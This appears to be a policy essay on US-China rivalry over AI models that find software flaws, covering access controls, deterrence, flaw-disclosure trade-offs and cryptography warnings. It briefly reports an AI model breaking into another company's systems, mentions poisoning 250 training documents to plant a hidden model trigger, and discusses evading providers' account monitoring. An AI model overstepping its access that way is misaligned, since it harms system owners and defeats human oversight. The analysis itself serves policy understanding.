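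China also has reasons to hesitate to use foreign models. Lohn thinks its companies are competing less to build the most capable model than to spread cheap, freely available ones as widely as possible. The government may also fear relying on foreign technology, particularly since researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger in it. These concerns apply more to a model that runs a ministry's services than to one that hackers use against a foreign network, so they are a weak reason to expect restraint from the intelligence services.

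AI companies hold thousands of reports on unfixed software flaws, and Lohn thinks this backlog makes them even more attractive to thieves. Someone who stole Anthropic's list could start attacking at once, without needing Mythos or the chips and expertise to run it. The risk grows when the model finds flaws faster than people can fix them, so faster patching would also reduce what could be stolen.

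Lohn wants the US government to set specific security standards for the largest AI developers. California and New York have laws on the subject, but their requirements are general. Pipeline and railway operators already have to follow federal cybersecurity directives, and Washington could similarly require AI companies at least to report breaches. Lohn would also require companies to prove they can protect their technology before they receive public help with energy, finance and regulation. These measures would be useful whether or not the United States decides to help Chinese defenders, because the terms of an agreement can't control how a stolen model is used.

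### What the controls achieve

Money is a small obstacle for a state or a large company. At the $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing's members, 29 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $3.6 million. Keeping accounts open is harder. When a provider closes them, a reseller or laboratory has to keep finding new identities and accept interruptions, which makes large projects slower and more expensive.

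Large-scale use is easier to hide when a model has many legitimate customers. Chinese laboratories appear to have collected tens of millions of answers from Anthropic's ordinary models, which have many users. An organisation on a short list of customers, connecting from known addresses, would find it much harder to send that many requests unnoticed.

Hackers who use an American company's model through an account also leave records with that company. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign and count the exchanges in the distillation campaigns because both went through its service. A hacker who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves no such record. Chinese state hackers who want secrecy therefore have good reason to use the Chinese model wherever it is good enough, so American companies' controls matter most for abilities that model doesn't yet have, such as taking over a well-secured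 network.

A determined intelligence service could probably use even one of those stronger models for a single important operation, through a stolen access key or a person inside an approved organisation. Using it against thousands of networks for months would be much harder, because each request would give the developer another chance to notice the intruder and cut off access.

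## Would a US lead or rough parity make the two countries safer?

Company controls mainly preserve an American advantage, because they matter most for the abilities that Chinese models still lack. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The opposing view is that a country that fears falling behind takes more risks than one that has caught up.

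### The case for staying ahead

An attacker may hold back because the attack would probably fail or because the victim could hit back hard. A better model helps a country deter attacks in both ways, since the country can use it to repair its own software first and to find more flaws in an opponent's systems for use in retaliation.

In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, describes hacking as a race between attackers and defenders. If only the attacker has a model like Mythos and the defenders don't know about the flaws in their software, he says, "it's pretty open season". He thought Mythos could give Ukraine the advantage over Russia if Russia didn't have it.

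The war in Ukraine also suggests that the advantage might be limited, since hacking has affected the battlefield much less than electronic warfare, such as jamming. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, recalls in the same discussion that Russian hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in December 2015 by carefully running the attack by hand. A year later, they tried an automated attack, which cut power for only about an hour. A Mythos-class model might have carried out the second attack better, but one blackout rarely determines whether a country survives a war.

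A lead also gives the United States something to bargain with, since China may make concessions to get abilities it can't yet build. This advantage shrinks as Chinese companies learn to build them. An offer to scan Chinese banks' software with Mythos 5 would have been worth more in June than in December, by which time Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who values the lead for bargaining therefore has a reason to offer a deal early, as the essay *Before parity* proposed in the spring.

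Whether the US lead is a defence, as Bessent claims, depends on how Americans use it. A stronger American model doesn't protect a US hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches.

### The case for rough parity

Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, argued for parity at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called the Americans "astute" for creating Project Glasswing and complained that they could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws while China couldn't even get a glimpse of the model. He said a Chinese equivalent would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like that between nuclear-armed states.

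Parity might also make the weaker side less desperate. A government that expects its rival to pull further ahead has reason to act while it still can. It might steal the rival's model, sabotage the companies that build it or, in a crisis, attack. Lohn makes a mild version of this argument, that restrictions give China a stronger motive for theft.

A US lead could encourage an early Chinese attack, because American repairs would leave China with fewer networks to attack the longer it waited. Suppose that Chinese hackers can get into 100 American networks, and that defenders shut them out of 10% of the remaining networks each month. After seven months, the hackers can get into only 48. Chinese commanders who already thought a war over Taiwan was likely could therefore attack about twice as many networks by acting immediately as by waiting seven months.

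An equally good Chinese model would relieve this pressure by finding new ways into American networks as fast as repairs closed the old ones. But China would then feel secure because those networks stayed open to attack, which few American officials would accept as safety. Repairs also reduce the harm an early attack could do, so the United States may still be better off making them.

Another reason the danger of a surprise attack is smaller than it was with nuclear missiles is that the side attacking first must expect retaliation, whether it is ahead or behind. Nuclear planners feared a first strike that would destroy their missiles before they could launch them. But hackers whose country has lost its power grid can still work from other countries, using copies of their tools kept elsewhere.

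The other main argument for parity is about negotiation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in Track 2 meetings, describes a view held by some Chinese observers that Washington seeks talks and limits when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. On this view, China has to catch up before the United States will bargain seriously.

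Cold War history only partly supports this idea. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, a practice that endangered both. They did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

The events of 2026 don't fit the theory well either. The two governments agreed in May to start talking about AI safety, a few weeks after Mythos had given the United States a large new advantage in hacking. By the time they met in November, a Chinese model had matched Mythos 5 on networks with basic protection, but the meeting's published results included no limits on hacking. A few months is too short to settle the question, but so far China's catching up has not led to any visible agreement that it couldn't have had before.

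### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether Mythos was the atomic bomb of cybersecurity. Both are powerful technologies that one country had first, but their differences affect the arguments for a US lead and for parity.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|---|
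| Proving the threat | A test shows that the weapon works and costs one bomb | Revealing an exploit lets the target repair the flaw |
| Identifying the attacker | Radar can usually trace a missile to its launch site | Investigators may need months, and the accused can deny it |
| Defence | Very little stops a large attack | Patches and monitoring can stop many attacks |
| Who has the ability | Nine countries | Anyone who can run a capable open-weight model |
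| Use | None in war since 1945 | Spying every day |

An exploit loses its value once the target knows about it, so a government can't easily use one as a threat. Buchanan has long argued that hacking is better for "shaping" (quietly improving one's own position, as a card player does by stealing a card) than for "signalling" (persuading the other player to change how they play). Buchanan expects a government that wanted to attack with a model like Mythos to keep the model secret, so that nobody would look for the flaws it had found.

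Showing what a model can do doesn't require revealing the exploits it finds. When Britain's AISI published the Zero Energy results, Chinese officials learned roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra could do, but OpenAI didn't have to reveal a flaw in any real product. A government can advertise its general ability in the same way while hiding its plans. Buchanan accepts that this might deter a little. But the threat is vague, because the opponent doesn't know which of its systems would fail. The government making the threat can't be sure either, since a routine update might fix the flaw it planned to use.

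Deterrence is even weaker because attackers are hard to identify. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 15 from retaliation. If the victim is certain to identify the attacker, the attacker loses 5 overall. If the victim has only a 50% chance, the attacker loses 7.5 on average from retaliation and so gains 2.5 overall. The victim can restore deterrence by threatening retaliation that would inflict a loss of more than 20, or by raising its chance of identifying the attacker above two thirds.

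A US lead would help make the threat stronger, because that requires powerful tools for attack. Identifying attackers more reliably requires investigators, records and cooperation between countries, all of which the United States could improve whether or not it keeps its lead. Open-weight models may make identification harder. If a Chinese agency, a criminal gang and a Russian contractor all use Kimi K3.1 Pro, investigators may be able to tell from the methods which model was used, but not who ran it.

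Attacks can also do more damage than the attackers intended. In 2017, a self-spreading North Korean program disrupted English hospitals, though Buchanan doubts that North Korea meant to launch an attack on that scale. The same year, a Russian program called NotPetya also spread by itself and probably caused more than $10 billion of damage, which Buchanan thinks is still the record for a destructive cyberattack. A victim might retaliate for unintended harm. Neither a lead nor parity removes this risk, but quick communication between the two governments might.

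The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on the number of countries and groups involved. Two governments could manage most of the Cold War nuclear danger because hardly anyone else had the weapons. Moonshot released its model to the whole world, so if the release brought a Chinese ministry to parity with Washington, it also gave criminals a better tool for attacking Chinese banks. Geopolitechs points out that if the United States locked its strongest models away and China didn't, terrorists and gangs could get the same abilities from the Chinese side, and the reverse would be just as true. Both governments therefore have a reason to want common controls on the most dangerous models, whichever is ahead.

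The nuclear comparison supports parity less than Zhou suggests. Having the same tools doesn't help either government identify who attacked it, and it doesn't deter criminals. A US lead is more useful if Americans use it to repair software, but it lasts only months and makes China suspicious. Helping a Chinese hospital repair its software would not create parity in attack, so people who favour a lead can still support limited help. To have its own deterrent, China would need much more, probably the weights of a model.

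### What Beijing says it fears

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article of 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Chen wrote that the two models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malicious code, and that this posed a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure (reported in Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

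Chen listed six risks from AI and put the effect on political security first, ahead of the change in hacking. The article's title calls for a "comprehensive AI security barrier", so it was partly an argument for stronger controls at home. The article appeared ten days before Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. Chen's ministry collects zero-days, and its minister would benefit from a larger budget for that work. Even if Chen's motives are mixed, the fear is reasonable, because an American agency with Mythos could do to Chinese networks what Chen describes.

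Press reports that the NSA uses Mythos against foreign targets make the fear more concrete. They are weaker evidence than the court documents in the case of the Chinese hacking group QTFY, and the NSA has little reason to confirm them. Even people close to Anthropic may not know the details. Asked on ChinaTalk whether the US government was allowed to use the model, Buchanan said he didn't know the details of its arrangements with the company. Chinese planners may worry about the possibility even without confirmation, because they know that the NSA spies on China and that an American company controls the model.

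Beijing also objects to exclusive clubs of the kind Li Yan described. China prefers to discuss AI through the United Nations, with developing countries taking part. According to Geopolitechs, some analysts worry that a deal between only the United States and China would undermine this position. Chinese membership of Glasswing would raise the same worry. A Chinese bank might gain from joining an American company's programme, but the Chinese government would then find it harder to criticise such exclusive programmes.

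Distrust limits what China could accept even in a fair agreement. Verifying limits on an AI model might require inspectors to see its weights, code and training data, and some Chinese experts fear that such inspections would become a way of spying on Chinese companies. Without inspections, promises would be hard to check. Chinese observers also doubt that an agreement with one American president would survive Congress or the next election. Bessent gives them another reason for doubt by asking China to cooperate on risk while defending the American lead as protection against Chinese models.

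### Would China share in return?

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and companies would get simpler licences for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

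The draft restricts remote use less than the American order of June, which cut off foreigners who only used Anthropic's models over the internet. If the draft became law as written, a bank in Chicago could still use a Chinese company's model through an online account or download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already public. China therefore shares models more freely than the United States does, though a company that built a much stronger model might need a licence to install it abroad.

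The US is more open than China about software flaws, but less open about access to AI models. China's 2021 rules limit what people there may tell foreigners about unpublished flaws, while Anthropic keeps Mythos from most of the world but reports flaws to maintainers wherever they live. Trading access for access would give American defenders little, because Chinese companies already offer them most of the access they could use.

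Americans would gain more from reports of software flaws. 360 says its AI agent has found flaws in Microsoft Office, and a promise to report every such flaw promptly to Microsoft would be useful. The 2021 rules already allow this because Microsoft makes the product. Asking the Ministry of State Security to stop using such reports for attacks would be harder, because nobody outside the ministry could check whether it had stopped.

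### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

Before 2026 the two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans mainly wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese criticised American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs, many on the American side were dissatisfied and complained that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. Later that year the United States held a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and didn't invite China.

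Mythos probably helped revive the talks. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing, including threats from non-state groups. At the May summit the two countries agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, as Chow reported.

China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade talks were an odd setting for discussing software flaws, which need engineers more than tariff experts. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so a deal on access could have started there if either side wanted one.

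During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the governments agreed to hold another session in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts.

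A channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. An OpenAI model has already broken into another company's systems. If an American model did the same to a Chinese power company, the company's operators might reasonably assume that the NSA was responsible. A quick warning from Washington could stop the Chinese government from retaliating, provided that Beijing believed it. The channel would be much less useful for ordinary spying, which neither government is likely to report.

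The governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. They left the practical questions to November because time was short in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media. The account said the November session had two tasks. The governments were to agree on how to classify AI risks by seriousness, and on which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so. The account also wanted China to take a full part in discussions of AI and more countries to be heard. By 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

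Expectations for the Shenzhen meeting were fairly high. In October, unnamed sources told reporters that the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the meeting would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

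Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no agreement on military decisions. It reports a more general call from Xi for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump also opposed global rules on AI during the visit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

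It is unclear whether the separate November session took place. Neither Bessent's remarks after the trip nor the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting mentions one. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. No session had been reported by early December. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, they may have met without announcing it, or they may have missed the date.

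Access to American models does not appear in the September texts, Bessent's plans for Shenzhen, the Chinese preview or the accounts of the November meeting. Officials may plausibly have raised it privately, given Beijing's reported resentment at being shut out, but the only known request is one a think tank representative made in Singapore in April. The US government has since tightened its controls, restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.

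## Can China be helped to fix software without being given the model?

If Chinese access came up in Miami, Trump could more easily defend offering to help repair Chinese software than offering the model itself. The most detailed proposal for such help is still the supervised scan in *Before parity*, an unsigned essay that China Books Review published in April. No official or company has publicly adopted the idea.

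### How a supervised scan would work

The essay describes the scan in only three sentences. Anthropic's engineers would test the code of the agreed Chinese firms, up to a fixed number of tokens, in exchange for "Chinese restraint". Institutions in allied countries would face fewer restrictions.

The essay doesn't define restraint, but it makes the offer just after predicting that Washington will tighten chip controls and that Beijing will see this as a breach of the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025. Restraint therefore seems to mean not retaliating over chips. If so, the exchange is lopsided, because chip controls hold back China's whole AI industry, while scans would help only a few firms. Washington would gain more from an end to break-ins at American power companies. The essay does propose linking deeper cooperation to measurable changes in China's hacking, but these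 are hard to measure when groups like Volt Typhoon hide by using their victims' own tools.

Suppose a Chinese grid operator is on the list. Anthropic would not put the model's weights in a Chinese data centre, so the operator's code would have to go to computers that Anthropic controls, where Anthropic's engineers could read it. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to pass a security assessment before they send important data abroad, so Beijing would probably have to approve each scan. The operator could send only object code, but this would make flaws harder to find.

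Suppose the scan finds 20 flaws: 14 in programs the operator wrote, four in a component from a Chinese supplier and two in Linux. The operator can repair the 14 itself, but lawyers disagree about whether it must report them. It has to tell the supplier about the four in its component, and the supplier then has two days to tell the industry ministry, MIIT.

The two Linux flaws are the ones that matter to Americans, because servers in Chicago run the same code. If Anthropic includes them in its report, Chinese officials may learn about them before Linux's maintainers have written a fix. Anthropic could instead tell only the maintainers, and the operator would get the fix when everyone else does. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the agreement would have to state it openly, because the operator would be accepting a report that omits flaws Anthropic knows about.

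China's 2021 rules limit what people can tell foreigners about unpublished flaws, so the operator's programmers might break the law if they confirmed to Anthropic that the supplier's component had a flaw. Beijing would need to grant an exemption.

The essay gives no figure for the cap, but the search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost a little less than $20,000. At the price Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing's members, $20,000 would buy at most 160 million output tokens. If twenty firms each used up a cap of that size, the total would be $400,000, which is a small sum for a power company or a large bank.

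A cap on scanning does little to control the risk, because the danger depends more on which code Anthropic scans than on how much. A short scan of a widely used encryption library could reveal more about American systems than a long scan of a grid operator's billing program. A rule limiting scans to software that only the firm uses would work better.

The scarcest resource is people. Anthropic already has a long backlog of open-source flaws to review, and an engineer who spends a month on a Chinese power grid's software can't spend that month on the backlog. The Chinese firm's own programmers could do much of the checking, since they know the code better than anyone at Anthropic.

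### Why either government might refuse

After the scan, Anthropic would hold a list of ways to break into the Chinese grid. Beijing could not verify that the company had deleted the list or kept it from the US government, and an American court could order the company to hand it over. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). A Chinese official would expect them to do the same with flaws in the Chinese grid.

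Anthropic is also an awkward partner for political reasons. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry publicly rejected the chief executive's appeal to Washington in September. The minister of state security had called Mythos a danger to Chinese infrastructure that same month. Beijing would find it hard to explain why the company should now inspect that infrastructure.

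Beijing might be least willing to list the firms that most need a scan. China Books Review points out that major Chinese platforms are designed to meet the government's demands for surveillance, which gives a capable attacker an unusually large target. But a scan would show American engineers how the state watches those platforms' users, so Beijing would probably offer a bank or a grid operator instead.

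China has reasons to accept a scan by an American company. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing privately fears the model, and a scan would show the Chinese side some of what Mythos can find. But a scan has become less useful since November, because a Chinese firm can now run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers without showing its code to anyone. An American scan is worth exposing the code only for flaws that Kimi misses, and no one has measured how many there are.

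Washington's main objection would be losing ways into Chinese networks. An administration that approved the scan would also have to explain why American engineers were fixing a Chinese bank's software while American hospitals still had unpatched systems. Allies, who lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, might be even angrier. The essay's promise of fewer restrictions for allied institutions would address part of their complaint, but only if they get access first.

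### A pause after each leap in ability

*Before parity* also proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a later model crosses a clearly defined threshold above the existing state of the art. Beijing would promise to observe one too if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.

The essay leaves open what the leading country would have to give up during this period. Its companies might have to keep the model off the market, or its government might have to not use it for attacks. Other countries can easily check whether a model is on sale, but they have no way to tell whether the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security is using it.

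About two months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5. That interval helped Glasswing's members, but Chinese defenders could only install the patches those members published. A catch-up period gives China little unless it also receives scans or flaw reports, so Beijing would have good reason to ask for that help as well as the time.

Two months may also be too short. In the earlier illustration, a Chinese bank needed 90 days to get and install a fix after it was published, and finding the flaw and writing the fix take time before that. A pause long enough for slow defenders would cost a developer several months of sales.

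The period would also need a starting signal. A test like Zero Energy could provide one, since it clearly separated OpenAI's newest models from an older one. But a British government institute runs that test, and a Chinese company would have little reason to submit an unreleased model to it. American companies might also delay testing if a high score meant they could not sell.

Open-weight models make the Chinese half of the promise harder to keep. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks of launching it. Beijing could order a longer pause, but no government could restore it once any company published early. The United States would also have to give something up now, while China would do so only if it took the lead, when Washington would have little power to hold it to its word. The essay accepts this risk because it assumes that China will catch up and that norms are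 easier to set before it does.

### Reports, early notice and patches

American companies can also help Chinese defenders without anyone in China handing over code. Anthropic could buy a Chinese-made router or download a copy of Kylin's operating system, scan it for flaws and report them to the maker. Neither government would have to negotiate a list of firms. The reports would protect both people in China and the foreign companies and households that use Chinese equipment.

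MIIT would learn of each flaw within two days of the manufacturer learning of it. For a product made in China, this adds less to the state's power than it seems to, because Chinese law already lets the security services demand the manufacturer's help. The reports would do more harm to American spies, who might be using the same flaws. A manufacturer might also ignore a report from Anthropic, or have no one responsible for receiving it.

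Giving Chinese versions of open-source projects early notice of flaws is a worse trade-off. Suppose openEuler joined the private list for Linux distributors and received the maximum 14 days' warning of a flaw. In the earlier illustration, this would shorten a Chinese bank's exposure from 89 days to 75. But openEuler's developers make a product that contains the flaw, so they would probably have to report it to Chinese officials within two days. Those officials could then know about a flaw in servers all over the world for 12 days before the fix came out. After the attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft judged this kind of risk too great and stopped sending Chinese companies demonstration code in advance.

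Publishing fixes that already fit Chinese systems could save more time than giving early notice. Much of the delay with Copy Fail arose because the fix did not fit the older kernels in those systems. openEuler's code is public, so the people who repair Linux, or a company with spare AI capacity, could prepare versions of a fix for those kernels and publish them on the same day as the original. If this removed the 30 days of merging in the illustration, the bank's exposure would fall to 59 days (60 − 1). If openEuler still needed five days for testing, it would be 64. Both are shorter than the exposure with 14 days' notice, and no Chinese official would learn of the flaw before anyone else.

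| Option | What it protects | What it reveals | Who is likely to know before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised scan | Software that chosen Chinese firms wrote or bought | The firms' code and its weaknesses | Anthropic, the firm, often Chinese officials and perhaps American ones |
| Flaw reports to Chinese makers | Users of Chinese products at home and abroad | Flaws in those products | Anthropic, the maker and MIIT |
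| Early notice to Chinese versions of open-source projects | Servers that run those versions, up to 14 days sooner | Flaws in code used worldwide | The original project, the Chinese one and probably MIIT |
| Fixes prepared for Chinese versions and published with the original | The same servers, up to 30 days sooner | Nothing beyond the public patch | The finder and the original project |
| Public patches only | Anyone who adapts and installs them | The old mistake, to everyone at once | The finder and the original project |

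Public patches are the default, and they require no negotiation from Washington. But of the options in the table, only scans and reports to makers cover software written solely by Chinese companies. Reports require much less trust on either side than scans do.

### When does a country gain by disclosing a flaw?

An American agency that learns of a flaw in software both countries use can have it repaired or keep it for spying. Let *E* be the value of keeping the flaw, *D* the damage the United States would suffer if China found and used it, and *p* the chance that China finds it. Keeping the flaw brings a gain of *E* and an expected loss of *p* × *D*, so the agency should disclose it if

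*p* × *D* > *E*.

If *D* is 40 and *E* is 10, the gain from keeping the flaw secret equals the expected loss when *p* is 25%. When *p* is 40%, the gain is still 10 but the expected loss is 16, so disclosure is better.

AI raises *p* by increasing the number of capable teams and each one's chance of success. If *n* teams search independently and each has a chance *q* of finding the flaw, then *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With five Chinese teams and a 3% chance each, *p* is 14%, and the agency should keep the flaw. If cheap models allow 20 teams to search equally well, *p* rises to 46%. If better models instead raise each of the five teams' chances to 10%, *p* is 41%.

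The relevant figure is the chance of finding a flaw that an American model has already found. A model can clearly find such a flaw, and others trained on much the same public code may well find it too. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's test of Fable 5 in June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. That one experiment covered only a handful of flaws, and most of those Mythos Preview found were probably harder to find. An agency should still assume a higher *p* for a flaw that a model found in an afternoon than for one that took a skilled person a year to find.

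AI may also lower *E*, because an agency with a hundred ways into a network loses little by giving one up. But repairing one flaw also does little for a network with a hundred others, so *D* falls too. The effect on their ratio is unclear.

The formula leaves out the damage that still occurs after disclosure because some owners install the fix too late. If this is a share *u* of the damage, the rule becomes (*p* − *u*) × *D* > *E*. With *u* at 10% and the same values of *D* and *E*, *p* has to exceed 35% for disclosure to be the better choice. Faster patching therefore strengthens the case for disclosing flaws, as well as protecting owners directly.

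It also leaves out criminals. Suppose China has a 20% chance of finding the flaw and criminals, searching independently, have a 15% chance. Neither chance alone would justify disclosure, but the chance that at least one of the two finds the flaw is 32% (1 − 0.80 × 0.85). If criminals would do as much damage as China, the agency should disclose.

The risk of keeping a flaw secret also grows with time. If China has a 4% chance of finding the flaw each month, the chance that it will have found it is about 25% after seven months and 39% after a year. An agency that plans to use the flaw next month has a case for keeping it secret, but one that is saving it for a possible war over Taiwan probably doesn't. The American board that decides such cases reviews each secret flaw once a year, which is not often enough if rivals' models improve every few months.

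A spy agency knows what a flaw is worth to it, but the hospitals and banks that would suffer most of the damage don't attend the meeting. The estimate of *E* is therefore likely to be better informed, and perhaps more generous, than the estimate of *D*.

The formula's largest gap concerns China's own software. *D* counts only damage to the United States, so it is close to zero for a program that only a Chinese grid operator uses. Under the rule, the United States would then keep the flaw secret however likely others are to find it. An American government that follows its narrow interest will report flaws in Linux and stay silent about flaws in the software Chinese defenders most need help with. It would report those flaws too only if it counted the harm that would spread from a Chinese blackout, gave some weight to Chinese patients and customers, or got something from Beijing in return.

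### Locks on nuclear weapons

McGuire wants to cut China off from American models, but argues in the article on FT中文网 that the two countries could still work together on AI safety. As a precedent, McGuire says the United States kept its technology from the Soviet nuclear programme but "eventually shared" permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The article does not specify whether the United States shared devices, designs or only the idea. The difference matters because a country that hears of the idea can build its own lock and doesn't have to trust an American one. The United States took one early step in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan that Soviet officials could read. The nearest equivalent in software is publishing a patch or a method for finding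 flaws. A scan by Anthropic's engineers would require far more trust.

A lock on a nuclear weapon makes the weapon harder to misuse and gives its owner no new way to attack. Mythos finds software flaws, and the same knowledge can be used to repair a Chinese server or break into an American one. Locks on Soviet weapons also protected Americans directly, because a missile launched without authorisation might have hit the United States. Patching a Shanghai bank's software protects Americans only if problems there would otherwise have spread to them.

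The precedent fits some other knowledge that American companies have, such as how to stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment or how to protect a model's weights from theft. These methods make an existing model harder to misuse without teaching anyone to attack, and McGuire has guardrails of this kind in mind. Sharing them would help keep Chinese models out of criminals' hands, but it would not repair the software in Chinese hospitals. Even sharing these methods could make a government bolder, as American policymakers feared when they considered giving nuclear locks to Pakistan.

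### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that these networks already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's standards.

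Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source three days later. Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They are moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The remedy is therefore public, even though the weakness is secret, and a bank in Shanghai can follow the advice as soon as a bank in London can. The joint statement came out early on 6 December, Beijing time, and a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI、Anthropic再联发声明* (2026), was online by 9:44 that morning.

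This was possible because the remedy replaces one kind of mathematics with another. Advice to adopt the new standards reveals much less than an ordinary patch, which changes a few lines and so reveals the old mistake, as the Copy Fail fix did. For software, the closest equivalent is a warning to switch off a component until a fix arrives. An attacker can learn from the warning which component is flawed, but not what the flaw is.

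Some clues still got out. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption, was affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. A Chinese laboratory now knows that there is something to find and roughly where to look, which raises *p*.

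The companies seem to think *p* is high. Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and adds that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, but it isn't clear from the statement whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third laboratory with a comparable model would probably find them too.

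Publishing only the remedy also lets the US government keep part of *E*. American networks can move first, while anyone who moves slowly stays exposed to those who know the weakness. Britain has been told more than the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, could confirm that the discovery was new and valid. No report mentions a briefing for China.

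Chinese institutions also find it harder to choose a remedy. Many use SM2, a Chinese encryption standard built on elliptic curves, and have to guess whether the weakness affects it. They could adopt the American post-quantum standards, but Beijing wants domestic ones, and researchers using AI have just found 25 critical weaknesses in the Chinese proposals. There is some doubt about the American standards too, because Anthropic recently published papers on a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods. The company says this attack is unrelated to the secret findings.

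Replacing cryptography takes years in a large organisation. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the United States and Britain aim to finish the change by the start of 2031. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and American agencies presumably do the same with Chinese ones. If a Chinese ministry changed its encryption tomorrow, that would protect its future messages but not those already recorded.
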